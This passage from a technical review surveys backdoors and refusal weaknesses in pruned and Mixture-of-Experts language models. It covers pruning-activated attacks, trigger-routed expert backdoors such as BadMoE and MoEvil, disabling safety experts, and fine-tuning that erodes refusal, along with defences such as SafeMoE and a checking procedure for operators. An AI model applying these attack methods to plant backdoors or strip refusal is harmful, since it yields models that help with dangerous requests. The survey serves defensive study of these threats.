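One defense was to calibrate the pruning algorithm on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that it might identify the weights that matter for refusing. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, this cut the harmful compliance rate from 36.0% to 0.1% in Llama, from 89.3% to 1.0% in OLMo and from 86.7% to 3.7% in Qwen, but it also lowered average benchmark performance by 3.6 points. With Wanda it barely helped, and the rate stayed above 86% in all three models. This is probably because Wanda uses the calibration data only to choose which weights to delete, while SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the remaining weights.

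Calibrating on an unexpected kind of data didn't reliably prevent the attack. With Wanda at 50%, the tampered Qwen answered about 91% of harmful requests whether it was calibrated on school mathematics problems or a mixed collection of reasoning tasks. With SparseGPT, the rate was 90% when calibrated on the mathematics problems and 55% on the mixed collection. These results are the closest to calibrating on a user's own messages, and they give no reason to think an unusual writing style would disable the attack.

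Egashira and colleagues also tried putting the cancelling weights back after pruning. When they restored exactly the right ones, the rate after Wanda pruning at 50% fell from 92.3% to 1.3% in Llama and from 93.0% to 14.0% in Qwen. But a user has to guess which weights those are from the tampered model alone, and with such guesses the rate fell only to 35.7% in Llama and 75.3% in Qwen. A user with the untampered original could presumably guess better, but wouldn't need to repair the tampered model because they could use the original instead.

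In one test, Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned Qwen on a mixture of general instructions and examples of refusal, and its harmful compliance rate fell to nearly zero within five training steps. General instructions alone made the model more useful but left the attack intact. The user therefore has to know what is wrong with the model to choose the right training data. Examples of refusal suit a model that answers harmful requests, but there is no reason to expect them to stop a model from inserting advertisements.

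Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, didn't help. The attack's success rates after quantization were between 85% and 128% of the original rates.

### Silent Until Sparse

*Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the 2:4 pattern. The four weights in the earlier example form one group in this pattern. 2:4 pruning usually chooses weights by size alone, so an attacker can predict exactly which ones it will delete.

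Some software complicates the prediction by reordering the columns of a layer's weights before pruning, so that more of the large weights survive. (It reorders the inputs to match, so this step alone doesn't change the output.) Take a row of eight weights in two groups:

0.6, 0.6, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1

Without reordering, pruning keeps 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3, which add up to 1.2, so the attack works. If the software first swaps the −0.5s with the 0.1 and −0.1, pruning keeps 0.6, 0.6, −0.5 and −0.5. The sum is then 0.2, as it was before pruning, and the attack fails. In Guo and colleagues' tests, reordering the weights reduced the average success rate of an earlier attack on image models, by Tian and colleagues (2022), from 99.4% to 67.9%.

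The stronger of the two versions of Silent Until Sparse avoids the problem by keeping every weight meant for deletion no larger than the median of its row. Pruning then keeps the larger half of the row even without reordering, and no reordering can improve on that. Guo and colleagues prove that, under this condition, pruning deletes the same weights with or without reordering.

That proof guarantees which weights pruning will delete, so the user ends up with exactly the pruned model that the attacker prepared. How often that model misbehaves has to be measured. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm chooses weights by size and that the user hasn't changed them before pruning. It doesn't extend to Wanda or SparseGPT, which also consider the calibration data.

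Guo and colleagues tested the attack on ten image classifiers and no language models. The trigger was a mark on the picture, such as a white patch. Under the stronger version of the attack, the classifiers put an average of 4.1% of marked pictures in the attacker's chosen class before pruning and 99.9% after. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 93%.

Luo and colleagues cite this work when they warn that attackers could exploit personalized pruning. It supports that claim only weakly, because the experiments used no personal data, and pruning by weight size alone would ignore such data anyway. The ETH Zurich results are better evidence about language models. The five tampered models answered between 64% and 80% of harmful requests after being pruned to the 2:4 pattern with Wanda.

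Guo and colleagues also claim that the backdoor survives the user's own fine-tuning. They pruned the models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary pictures, and the attack's success rate was still at least 99.7%. This agrees with the finding that fine-tuning on general instructions did not repair the pruned Qwen. Neither study tested fine-tuning a tampered model before pruning it. Personalization could well happen in that order, and the changed weights might weaken the attack or leave it unaffected.

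Three existing methods for detecting or removing backdoors also failed, but Guo and colleagues ran them before pruning, when the backdoor was still inactive. One of the methods deletes suspicious parts of the network. When the researchers pruned the models this method had supposedly cleaned, the backdoor worked at least 96.9% of the time. They recommend repeating backdoor checks after pruning and after any fine-tuning.

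A trigger makes this kind of attack harder to find than the one from ETH Zurich. A pruned language model that answers nine in ten harmful requests will fail any reasonable safety test, but one that does so only when given a trigger could pass, because the tester is unlikely to include the trigger by chance.

### Hidden behaviour in experts

In an MoE model, a supplier can also hide behaviour in an expert that ordinary inputs seldom reach. In the four-expert layer with k = 2, the token went to A and B, so an attacker could rewrite D completely without changing the layer's output for that token. Wang and colleagues express this as

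Δh = Σ wᵢΔᵢ

where Δh is the direct change in the layer's output, Δᵢ is the change in the output of altered expert i, and wᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The sum runs over the altered experts that the router selects. If it selects none of them, the direct change is zero. A trigger raises the altered experts' scores enough for the router to select them.

Wang and colleagues tested their attack, BadMoE, on Mixtral-8x7B, OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. With the trigger present, the models gave the attacker's chosen output in at least 97.8% of cases on every task except classifying emotions in tweets, where the rate ranged from 61.6% to 92.6%. Without the trigger, they performed about as well as models fine-tuned on the same task with no backdoor. The attacker's outputs were all fixed in advance, such as a wrong label, an insult or a stock refusal, so the experiment doesn't show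 that a trigger can make these models give detailed answers to dangerous questions.

Restoring the altered experts' original weights removed the backdoor in all three models. The trigger had succeeded in 196 to 199 of 200 attempts, depending on the model, and succeeded in none afterwards. Restoring the same number of other experts made no difference. This is good evidence that the backdoor depended on the altered experts, but restoring them requires a clean copy of the model and knowledge of which experts to replace.

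Looking for rarely used experts is an unreliable way to find the altered ones, because an expert rarely used on one task may be used often on another. In one test on OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, the two altered experts ranked 35th and 55th in use on general instructions. They ranked first and second when the model summarized conversations, and the summaries were still as good as before. When Wang and colleagues altered the experts that Mixtral used most for classifying news, the attack still succeeded every time.

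Routing statistics might not reveal the trigger either. The trigger raised the altered experts' combined probability by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, averaged over all tokens in a prompt.

Seven defences designed for dense models left BadMoE's success rate above 80%. One of them, an input filter called ONION, reduced an ordinary trigger's success rate on Mixtral from 97.5% to 36.5%, but BadMoE still succeeded 96.0% of the time. Removing the rarely used experts stopped the attack but badly damaged performance on unrelated tasks. Deleting experts to save memory might remove a backdoor by chance, but it isn't a reliable way to do so.

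A supplier who also controls the software that runs the model can attack by restricting the router's choice to particular experts. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* describes one such attack, BadSwitch. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version with the router working normally, it succeeded at most 15.7% of the time. This is a good reason to run a downloaded model with standard software instead of code that came with it.

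Some developers build an MoE model by combining language models that other people have fine-tuned, using each as an expert. In *MoEvil*, Kim, Na and colleagues study what happens when the supplier of one of these models is malicious. KAIST, the South Korean university where most of the team works, announced that they presented the work at a security conference in December 2025. According to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, *KAIST Researchers Expose Critical Security Flaw in MoE-Based AI Models* (2025), a single malicious expert raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to as much as 80% with no noticeable loss of performance.

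The MoEvil attack requires a way to get a malicious expert into the model. The summary mentions Google Gemini as an example of an MoE model, but using that type of architecture doesn't give outsiders a way to add an expert. The people most exposed are developers who assemble models from parts they found online. An operator who combines adapters from several sources takes a similar risk, although the evidence for MoEvil concerns whole models used as experts.

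### A procedure for checking the model

The checks should begin before the download and continue until the model is in the form that will serve users.

1. Get the weights from the original developer where possible, and compare the files' checksums with the published ones. A matching checksum shows that nobody has changed the files since their publication, but it can't show that the publisher is honest. For a modified model, find out which original it came from and keep a copy of that too. For a model assembled from other people's experts or adapters, do this for each part. Asia Business Daily reported on MoEvil that developers will need to verify the "source and safety of expert models" as well as their performance.

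2. Test the downloaded model and the original on the same harmful and harmless requests. Read some of the answers as well as counting refusals, because a count won't reveal inserted advertising. An unexpectedly good safety score is no proof of honesty, as the tampered Mistral showed.

3. Prune both models in several ways, even if only one version will go into service, and compare them again. The comparison with the original matters because pruning can also weaken refusal by accident. The honest Qwen's harmful compliance rate rose from 7.7% to 29.0% after Wanda pruned it to the 2:4 pattern. The tampered one reached 76.7%.

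4. Repeat the test with several sets of calibration data, including the data that will be used in service. A model calibrated on refusals may pass while a version calibrated on the user's messages fails. If each user gets a separately pruned model, each of those models needs its own test.

5. Test the finished model again with every other change in place, including fine-tuning, adapters, quantization and the number of experts per token. Egashira and colleagues cite attacks in which quantization or fine-tuning activates the hidden behaviour, so a user who never prunes still needs this step.

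Light pruning looks particularly useful for the third step. Magnitude pruning at 20% needs no calibration data, and in the five untampered models it changed the rates of harmful compliance, needless refusal and brand insertion by less than two percentage points. In every tampered model, it raised the rate of the targeted behaviour to at least 61.5%. A large jump after light pruning would therefore be a strong warning sign. Egashira and colleagues don't propose this as a detector, though, and an attacker who expected it could try to design a model that behaves normally under light pruning.

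If the operator plans to delete experts from an MoE model, the third step should also compare the downloaded model with the original after expert pruning.

A model that passes all these tests may still contain a backdoor with a trigger. BadMoE needed a trigger of only two tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion sequences of three. The tester doesn't know how long the trigger is or what the model will do in response, so a few thousand more test requests would hardly improve the odds of finding it. If the supplier is unknown and a trustworthy copy of the original is available, using the original is safer than continuing to test the altered one.

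## Finding out how far refusal depends on a few experts

Adapting an MoE model to a user changes some of its experts or how the model chooses among them. The risk to refusal depends partly on how many experts refusal relies on. If it relies on a dozen out of thousands, training or deleting those few could badly weaken refusal without making ordinary answers worse. If most of the network contributes, losing a few experts matters less, but an operator will find it harder to tell which change weakened refusal.

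### How SAFEx picks out experts

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) looks for these experts by comparing which ones a model uses on plainly harmful requests, disguised versions of those requests, and harmless requests. The researchers took the harmful requests from public test sets and disguised each one with jailbreak techniques, such as rewording it or changing its context.

For each collection X, they measured how busy each expert e was:

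p(e | X) = tokens on which e is active / all tokens

An expert can be used often in one batch of requests by chance. Lai and colleagues therefore drew several samples from each collection, ranked the experts by use in each sample, and kept only those near the top every time. If the most used experts are A, B and C in one sample and A, B and D in another, only A and B remain.

They then divided the remaining experts into two groups. The detection group, which supposedly recognizes harmful content, contained the experts that were often active on both plain and disguised harmful requests. The control group, which supposedly produces the refusal, contained the experts that were often active only on the plain ones. A disguise often gets the model to answer, so the experts that become less active on disguised requests may be the ones that would have made it refuse.

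These labels are guesses until somebody tests them. Neither definition uses the harmless requests, so an expert that is often active on all kinds of text would count as a detector. The token counts also include the model's responses, and refusals use different words from answers, so a "control" expert may only help produce the wording of a refusal without affecting whether the model refuses.

### Probing the experts and switching them off

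To test the detection group, Lai and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each expert's output to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also trained classifiers on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. The detection group's classifiers were consistently more accurate across the models. So the outputs of these experts contain more information about harm than those of the random experts, though the model may not use that information when it refuses.

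For the control group, the researchers switched the experts off and counted refusals again. The last column gives the refusal rate on disguised requests with all experts switched on.

| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals of disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
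| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a 22% fall in refusal for Qwen3, is in percentage points; the relative fall is 23.5%. Without twelve of its experts, 0.2% of the total, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3 did not refuse more than quadrupled, from 6.4% to 28.4%. That is a large effect for so few experts, but the model still refused seven in ten harmful requests, so most of its refusals don't need these twelve.

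The random experts served as a control only for the classifiers. Showing how special the twelve are would also require switching off twelve equally busy experts chosen at random. The closest test in the paper is a run without the repeated sampling, which selected 15 experts in Qwen3. Switching those off lowered refusals by only 7.0 points. This suggests that switching off a dozen or so busy experts doesn't always lower refusals by 22 points, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

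Other groups have found similar effects. Potraghloo and colleagues cite seven studies in which removing or steering a few experts or routers linked to refusal could eliminate it. In *GateBreaker*, disabling at most 2.9% of the neurons in the targeted expert layers raised the average harmful compliance rate of eight MoE models from 7.4% to 64.9%.

### Evidence that refusal is spread more widely

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, asked how much of a model's refusal a single expert can account for. In GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, they estimated the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues describe, both from a layer's full output and from the output of one expert. They compared how much refusal weakened when they subtracted each estimate.

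With the full-layer estimate, the models answered between 66% and 94% of harmful requests. With the single-expert estimate, they reached 78% of that level on average when the researchers could choose the expert from any layer. They reached 54% when the expert had to come from the layer that worked best for the full estimate, and using all the selected experts in that layer raised this only to 61%. Marbut and colleagues conclude that part of the refusal signal bypasses the experts. It could come from attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens.

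These percentages overstate the experts' importance because they include harmful answers that the models would have given without any intervention. With no intervention or system message, Mixtral answered 46% of the requests, half the 92% it answered with the full-layer estimate. The score without intervention would therefore have been 50%, compared with 49% for the single expert from the same layer. Averaged over all the models and system messages in the study, the score without intervention would have been 27%.

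The result is clearer for GPT-OSS, because it answered only 10% of the requests to begin with. The best estimate from a single expert raised this to 73%, and the estimate from the full layer raised it to 94%. With a longer system message containing safety instructions, the figures were 28% and 83%. One expert's output can therefore carry a strong refusal signal, but apparently much less of the refusal that depends on instructions in the prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention handles those instructions while the experts hold the refusal learned in training, but they haven't tested this directly.

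They also checked whether routing could be used to identify the experts that matter. In GPT-OSS without a system message, choosing the experts whose use differed most between harmful and harmless prompts gave better estimates than choosing experts at random, with average compliance of 32% against 12%. In OLMoE, the two methods showed no meaningful difference (27% against 28%). In Mixtral with a short safety message, random choice did better (21% against 4%).

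This is a reason to be wary of lists of "safety experts" made from routing counts, but it doesn't refute SAFEx. Marbut and colleagues counted experts only on the last five tokens of each prompt, so they would have missed any expert that becomes active only while the model writes its refusal. They suspect that their counts are more likely to identify experts that detect harm than experts that control the response.

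Their counts also included only the highest-scoring expert for each token, which can exaggerate small differences. GPT-OSS-20B selects four of 32 experts in each layer. On average, those four held 15% of the routing probability, compared with 12.5% if it were split evenly across all 32, and the top expert had only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. The formula in SAFEx likewise assumes one active expert per token in each layer, although Qwen3 selects eight.

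Another difficulty is that harmful and harmless requests tend to differ in topic. *RASET* (2026) tested the effect of topic using harmless coding and translation tasks, with and without an instruction that made the model refuse. Routing hardly changed when the model refused a task instead of doing it, but it changed a great deal between coding and translation. An expert that is often active on requests about explosives may therefore be a chemistry expert. The test doesn't rule out experts that respond to harm itself, because the model refused on instruction and didn't have to recognize a dangerous request.

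Fang (2026), in *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), goes further and argues that refusal is encoded in the routing, not in individual experts. When Fang made Qwen3-30B-A3B choose its experts at random, the model's refusal rate fell from 100% to 8.4%. This is weak evidence because random routing disrupts everything a model does, so the rate may have fallen only because the model could no longer write sensibly. The paper is also self-published.

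Fang's measurements of normal routing are more informative. Harmful requests used a narrower set of experts than harmless ones, with an entropy (a measure of spread) of 5.67 bits compared with 6.08. This is equivalent to spreading the work evenly over about 51 of the 128 experts in a layer instead of about 68. However, Fang found no identifiable group of safety experts.

The question is even less settled for very large models. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (September 2026) set out to measure how much of the refusal signal in an MoE model with 320 billion weights comes from the experts and how much comes from attention and the dense parts.

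### What these experiments can show

If a model stops refusing when some experts are switched off, refusal depends on those experts, but they may not be the only ones responsible. Suppose a model refuses whenever the contributions of ten experts add up to more than 1, and each contributes 0.12, for a total of 1.2. Switching off any two lowers the total to 0.96, and the model answers, although all ten were equally responsible. Conversely, if either of two experts is enough to make the model refuse, switching off only one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time might wrongly dismiss both.

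Switching off an expert in an MoE model brings another into use, as expert pruning does, so any change in the answer reflects both the loss and the replacement. The refusal rate may also fall because the model has started to write nonsense, so Marbut and colleagues counted incoherent responses separately.

Estimating a direction from one expert's output has a different weakness. The expert's input, the vector x, already contains the results of earlier layers and of attention, so the expert may only be passing on a decision computed elsewhere in the model.

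Transplanting weights comes closer to showing where refusal is stored, because it tests whether refusal moves with them. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) did this in two model families and found that refusal moved mostly with the feed-forward blocks, especially those in layers 8 to 11. Experts replace feed-forward blocks in an MoE model, so experts as a class plausibly hold much of what the model has learned about refusing. The result doesn't show that a few experts hold most of it, and the paper notes that finding where the information is stored doesn't explain how the model computes a refusal.

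Refusal probably depends on some experts far more than their number would suggest, but other parts of the network also contribute, and the balance differs between models. Although the question is unsettled, the SAFEx results give operators enough reason to avoid damaging experts that are heavily used on refused requests. The other results show that protecting only those experts may not preserve refusal.

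### Whether a prompt alone can redirect the model

All these interventions require access to the model's internals, which an ordinary user of a hosted service doesn't have. But the router's inputs are vectors computed from the prompt, so anyone who writes prompts can influence the routing.

In SAFEx, disguising the requests changed which experts were used most, and refusals in Qwen3 fell by 48.4 points, more than twice the effect of switching off the control group. The drop may not have come from steering tokens away from those experts, because a disguise changes the model's whole computation. Jailbreaks also work on models without routers. The dense Qwen3-32B, for example, refused 92.6% of the plain requests and 64.8% of the disguised ones.

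Lai and colleagues interpret the MoE model's larger fall as a sign that the design is fragile. Fang reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. One kind of jailbreak succeeded 6.9% of the time against it and 17.7% of the time against the dense Qwen3-4B. The choice of dense model probably explains much of the disagreement. Qwen3-4B uses about as many weights per token as the MoE model, while Qwen3-32B uses about ten times as many. Neither comparison isolates the effect of routing.

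The evidence is better that a change of routing can weaken refusal by itself. Marbut and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers left the prompt unchanged and forced or blocked particular experts, which mostly produced harmful compliance rates of 20% to 40%. Since prompts can alter routing, an attack through the prompt is plausible. One such attack, RouteHijack, has a reported average success rate of 69.3% across seven models. To measure how much of that success is due to routing, researchers would have to give a model the same prompts while keeping its routing as it was for the undisguised requests. If the model then refused, the change in routing would be the cause of the attack's success.

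A prompt that succeeds on an open model may not work on one whose internals are hidden. An attacker who can't observe the routing has to develop the prompt on another model and hope that the hidden one sends its tokens to experts that play a similar role. This gives some protection to a provider that trains its own model and keeps the weights secret, but much less to an operator who lightly adapts a public model, because the attacker can practise on the public original.

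### Repairing refusal in the experts

If refusal depends heavily on a few experts, a developer can try to strengthen them. The published abstract of *SAFEx* reports such a repair in addition to the original study. Lai and colleagues trained LoRA adapters in three configurations: on the control group, on the control and detection groups together, and on all experts. They then combined the resulting changes and applied them to the control group.

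The combination relies on subtracting an adapter's change from the weights. If training on unsafe answers produced the change BA, then using W − BA instead of W + BA should push the model away from such answers. According to the slides by Lai and colleagues, subtracting "toxic" changes suppressed unsafe responses, and adding changes learned from safe answers strengthened refusal. They report that modifying only a few experts significantly improved refusal of jailbreak prompts, without retraining the whole model.

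A repair of this kind can make the model depend even more on the same few experts. *MESA* instead trains a larger number of experts to refuse and adjusts the routers at the same time. When either random experts or the five or ten most safety-critical ones were switched off in tests, the resulting model withstood the loss better than both the original and one treated with SAFEx. This seems more suitable for a model that will later be adapted to individual users, since nobody knows in advance which experts a user's data will alter.

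A model can start refusing more often even though its weak experts have not improved. In preliminary experiments for *RASA* (2026), ordinary safety training of all the weights sometimes made jailbreaks less successful by changing which experts ran. The experts that had given the harmful answers changed little, so a later routing change could bring them back into use. RASA therefore holds the routing fixed while it retrains the experts that successful jailbreaks use most. It then trains the router to treat jailbreak prompts more like requests that the model handles safely.

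### What to record before changing the model

Anyone who plans to adapt a model should first record which experts it uses on harmful requests. Afterwards, the original routing can't be measured unless the operator has kept the original model. The record is also useful in training. *SafeMoE*, a defence against routing drift during fine-tuning, penalizes differences between the new routing weights and those of the original model.

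The operator should record the share of tokens that each expert processes and its average weight, counting every expert selected for a token, not only the top one. The operator should keep separate figures for the request and the response, because an expert that helps recognize harm may be active before the model writes anything, while one that shapes the refusal may become active later.

The test requests should include plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones. Harmless questions on the same subjects as the harmful requests, such as how to store household chemicals safely, are also useful. If the router selects an expert equally often for these questions and the harmful requests, the expert probably handles the subject rather than the danger. The operator should also record whether the model refused each request. The system message and the number of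 experts per token should match those planned for service, because the system message affects which parts of the model produce refusal, and running fewer experts can weaken refusal.

Repeating the measurement on several samples shows how much expert use varies by chance. If an expert processes 6% to 8% of the tokens across samples, a value of 7.5% after fine-tuning is within that range, but 2% is worth investigating.

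The record for Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up only about 400 kilobytes, at four bytes per number. It holds two numbers for each of 6,144 experts, measured on four kinds of request and separately for request and response. The operator should build it from test requests, not users' messages, because routing can reveal something about the text. The operator should also keep it private, since it would help an attacker decide which experts to target.

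The comparison with this record can't replace a test of refusal, because fine-tuning may change what the experts do with a token even if every token still goes to the same experts.

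## Fine-tuning a Mixture-of-Experts model on a user's data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 with general instructions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and three later ones for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can do severe damage. A filter for toxic text won't catch such examples.

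Researchers have since measured, mostly in dense models, which harmless examples most weaken a model's safety and how much the training settings matter. An MoE model has an additional weakness, because fine-tuning can change which experts process a harmful request.

### Harmless data that weakens refusal

Wang and colleagues first tracked how a model's weights changed during fine-tuning. They trained one copy of the model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. The differences between the weights of these copies and those of the original gave them a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

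While the weights were changing fastest, a separate model's safety rating of the answers fell only from about 5 to 4. The rating dropped below 1 after the weight changes had slowed. An operator who tests an adapter early in training and finds little change in safety could therefore wrongly conclude that further training is safe.

To find the examples responsible, Wang and colleagues computed the weight change that a single training step on example z would cause, and scored it as

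risk(z) = Σ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ)

Here uₘ is the change in weight matrix m, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix. All three are scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the matrices that the adapter changes. A matrix whose change has a dot product of 0.30 with the danger direction and 0.05 with the safety direction adds 0.25 to the risk. Scaling the changes matters for personal messages, which are often short. Without it, short answers tended to score high even when they did no more damage than long ones.

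The researchers then ranked the examples by risk. For each of five risk levels, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 1,000 examples. From the riskiest level to the safest, the Qwen3-8B copies trained on Dolly answered 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% of harmful test requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates ran from 79.8% down to 4.7%. Two users with equally innocent data could therefore end up with adapters that differ greatly in safety.

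These rates don't show how often accidents happen in practice, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a learning rate (the size of each training step) that weakened refusal strongly, and they went through the data ten times. Part of the risk seems to be visible in the text. When a standard reward model rated how safe each example looked, the average gap between the riskiest and safest levels was 43.8 percentage points, compared with 49.9 for the new score. The reward model was much less reliable at ordering the levels in between.

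The learning rate also affects safety when users are honest. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three dense models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate weakened refusal more in all three models and on most tasks. It also tended to give better task accuracy, so an operator who looks only at accuracy would choose it. At the higher rate, Llama 3 answered 31.0% of harmful requests after training on school mathematics, compared with 14.0% after training on translation.

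This contradicts an earlier study, which concluded that honest users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident when fine-tuning on a specific task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used lower learning rates and models that were better at refusing before fine-tuning.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, studied which tokens within an answer make a model less safe during fine-tuning. Their stated aim is to make personalized assistants safer. They compared a fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the safe original and a deliberately harmful version. The predictions shifted most toward the harmful version in the first few tokens of the answer, where a refusal would normally begin. Excluding the first five tokens of every answer from training improved safety, but the model learned its task less well. Some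 later tokens, including innocuous-looking ones, also contributed to the loss of safety.

Their method, TOSS, therefore scores every token with two reference models, one trained on harmful answers and the other on useful ones:

score = log pₕ − log pᵤ

Here pₕ and pᵤ are the probabilities that the harmful and useful models assign to the token. The score is zero when they are equal, and log 20, or about 3.0, when pₕ is 0.40 and pᵤ is 0.02. TOSS excludes the highest-scoring 10% of tokens from the training loss but keeps them as context for the tokens that follow.

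GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. With Llama 3, it preferred the TOSS model's answers to 87.5% of harmful requests in one test set and 68.4% of ordinary questions. For a method that discards whole examples, the figures were 68.8% and 57.4%. These are preference rates rather than refusal rates, so a model can win a comparison without refusing. A model trained after discarding tokens at random also won 65.0% of the comparisons on the harmful requests, so 50% is a misleadingly low baseline for judging TOSS.

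Li and colleagues' paper is about personalized assistants, but they trained their models on 90,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs and 22,000 harmful ones rather than on individual people's data. About a fifth of the training data was harmful, far more than in most people's messages. The models were also dense rather than Mixture-of-Experts.

### How fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests

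Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, studied routing drift in MoE models and developed SafeMoE to prevent it. For one layer and a harmful request x, they define drift as

drift(x) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight that the aligned model's router gives expert i, qᵢ is the weight after fine-tuning, and the sum runs over all the experts. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if the weights haven't changed.

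A larger drift doesn't always mean that different experts run. In the four-expert layer, the original weights of A, B, C and D were 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the layer ran A and B. If fine-tuning swaps the weights of B and C, the drift is about 0.04, and the layer runs A and C instead. If fine-tuning changes the weights to 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, the drift is about 0.17, but the layer still runs A and B.

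Kim and colleagues measured drift at the last token of each harmful request in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They fine-tuned each model on 5,500 ordinary instructions, and separately on a mixture of 5,000 dialogue summaries and 500 harmful answers. Drift grew throughout training on both datasets. The ordinary instructions noticeably increased compliance with harmful requests, and the mixture increased both drift and compliance much more. After training on the mixture, they examined OLMoE layer by layer and found that the upper layers drifted most.

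Routing drift and harmful compliance were strongly correlated during training. This is weak evidence that drift causes the loss of refusal, because anything else that grows during training would also correlate with harmful compliance. A better test would be to force a fine-tuned model to use its original routing and see whether it starts refusing again. The 2025 SafeMoE paper doesn't include such a test.

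Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse test in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse jailbreak prompts, then forced the model to use its original routing while it read each prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that received a safe response.

| Kind of jailbreak | Original model | After safety training | After safety training, with original routing |
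|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 47% | 99% | 61% |
| Nested stories | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 24% | 100% | 55% |

Restoring the old routing removed 51% to 73% of the improvement, so a change in routing can account for much of a change in refusal. But this experiment tested refusals that the model had gained from safety training. It doesn't show how many refusals an operator could recover this way after fine-tuning on a user's data had removed them. Forcing the old routing on a model whose other weights have changed may also disrupt it in ways unrelated to safety.

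### Penalizing routing drift with SafeMoE

During fine-tuning, SafeMoE minimizes

L(w) = L_task(w) + L_route(w)

where w stands for the weights in training and L_task is the usual loss on the task data. The second term is the penalty:

L_route(w) = average over x and l of KL( softmax(rₗ(x; w₀)/τ) ‖ softmax(rₗ(x; w)/τ) )

Here x is one of a fixed set of harmful requests and l is a layer. The aligned model's weights are w₀, and rₗ(x; w) is the list of raw scores that the router in layer l gives the experts at the last token of x. Computing the penalty requires only the harmful requests (100 by default), not answers to them.

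Lowering the temperature τ concentrates the penalty on the experts that the aligned model preferred. For example, dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 changes weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 into 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Kim and colleagues used the lowest temperature that reduced task accuracy by no more than 1%.

SafeMoE computes the aligned model's routing once, then trains on the task data and applies the penalty at intervals, by default once per pass through the data, because calculating both losses at every step would be slow.

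The next table compares SafeMoE with four defences designed for dense models. Each cell gives two harmful compliance rates, the first after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and the second after fine-tuning on database queries. Both training sets had 500 harmful answers mixed in. SafeInstr adds examples of safe answers, and SaLoRA starts the adapter from weights fitted to safe examples. Antidote repairs the model by pruning it, and SafeDelta keeps only the weight changes that offer the best trade-off between usefulness and safety.

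| Defence | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Added time, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% / 0% | 3% / 3% | 0% / 0% | |
| None | 62% / 64% | 49% / 37% | 70% / 72% | |
| SafeInstr | 46% / 41% | 11% / 8% | 25% / 21% | 2.0% |
| SaLoRA | 24% / 40% | 28% / 33% | 66% / 74% | 92.4% |
| Antidote | 40% / 44% | 18% / 29% | 70% / 62% | 0.7% |
| SafeDelta | 13% / 33% | 22% / 30% | 47% / 72% | 6.5% |
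| SafeMoE | 5% / 17% | 0% / 1% | 1% / 4% | 2.1% |

SafeMoE had the lowest rate in every case, and its task scores were within one point of those from fine-tuning without a defense. Its highest rate was 17%, for OLMoE trained on database queries.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned five larger models only on harmful examples. General knowledge here means the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test.

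| Model | Compliance before | Compliance, no defence | Compliance, SafeMoE | Knowledge, no defence | Knowledge, SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 84% | 7% | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% | 66.5 | 78.4 |

These are strong results against a user who deliberately trains on harmful answers. They are weaker evidence of how SafeMoE performs for an honest user, because every SafeMoE test in these tables included harmful training data.

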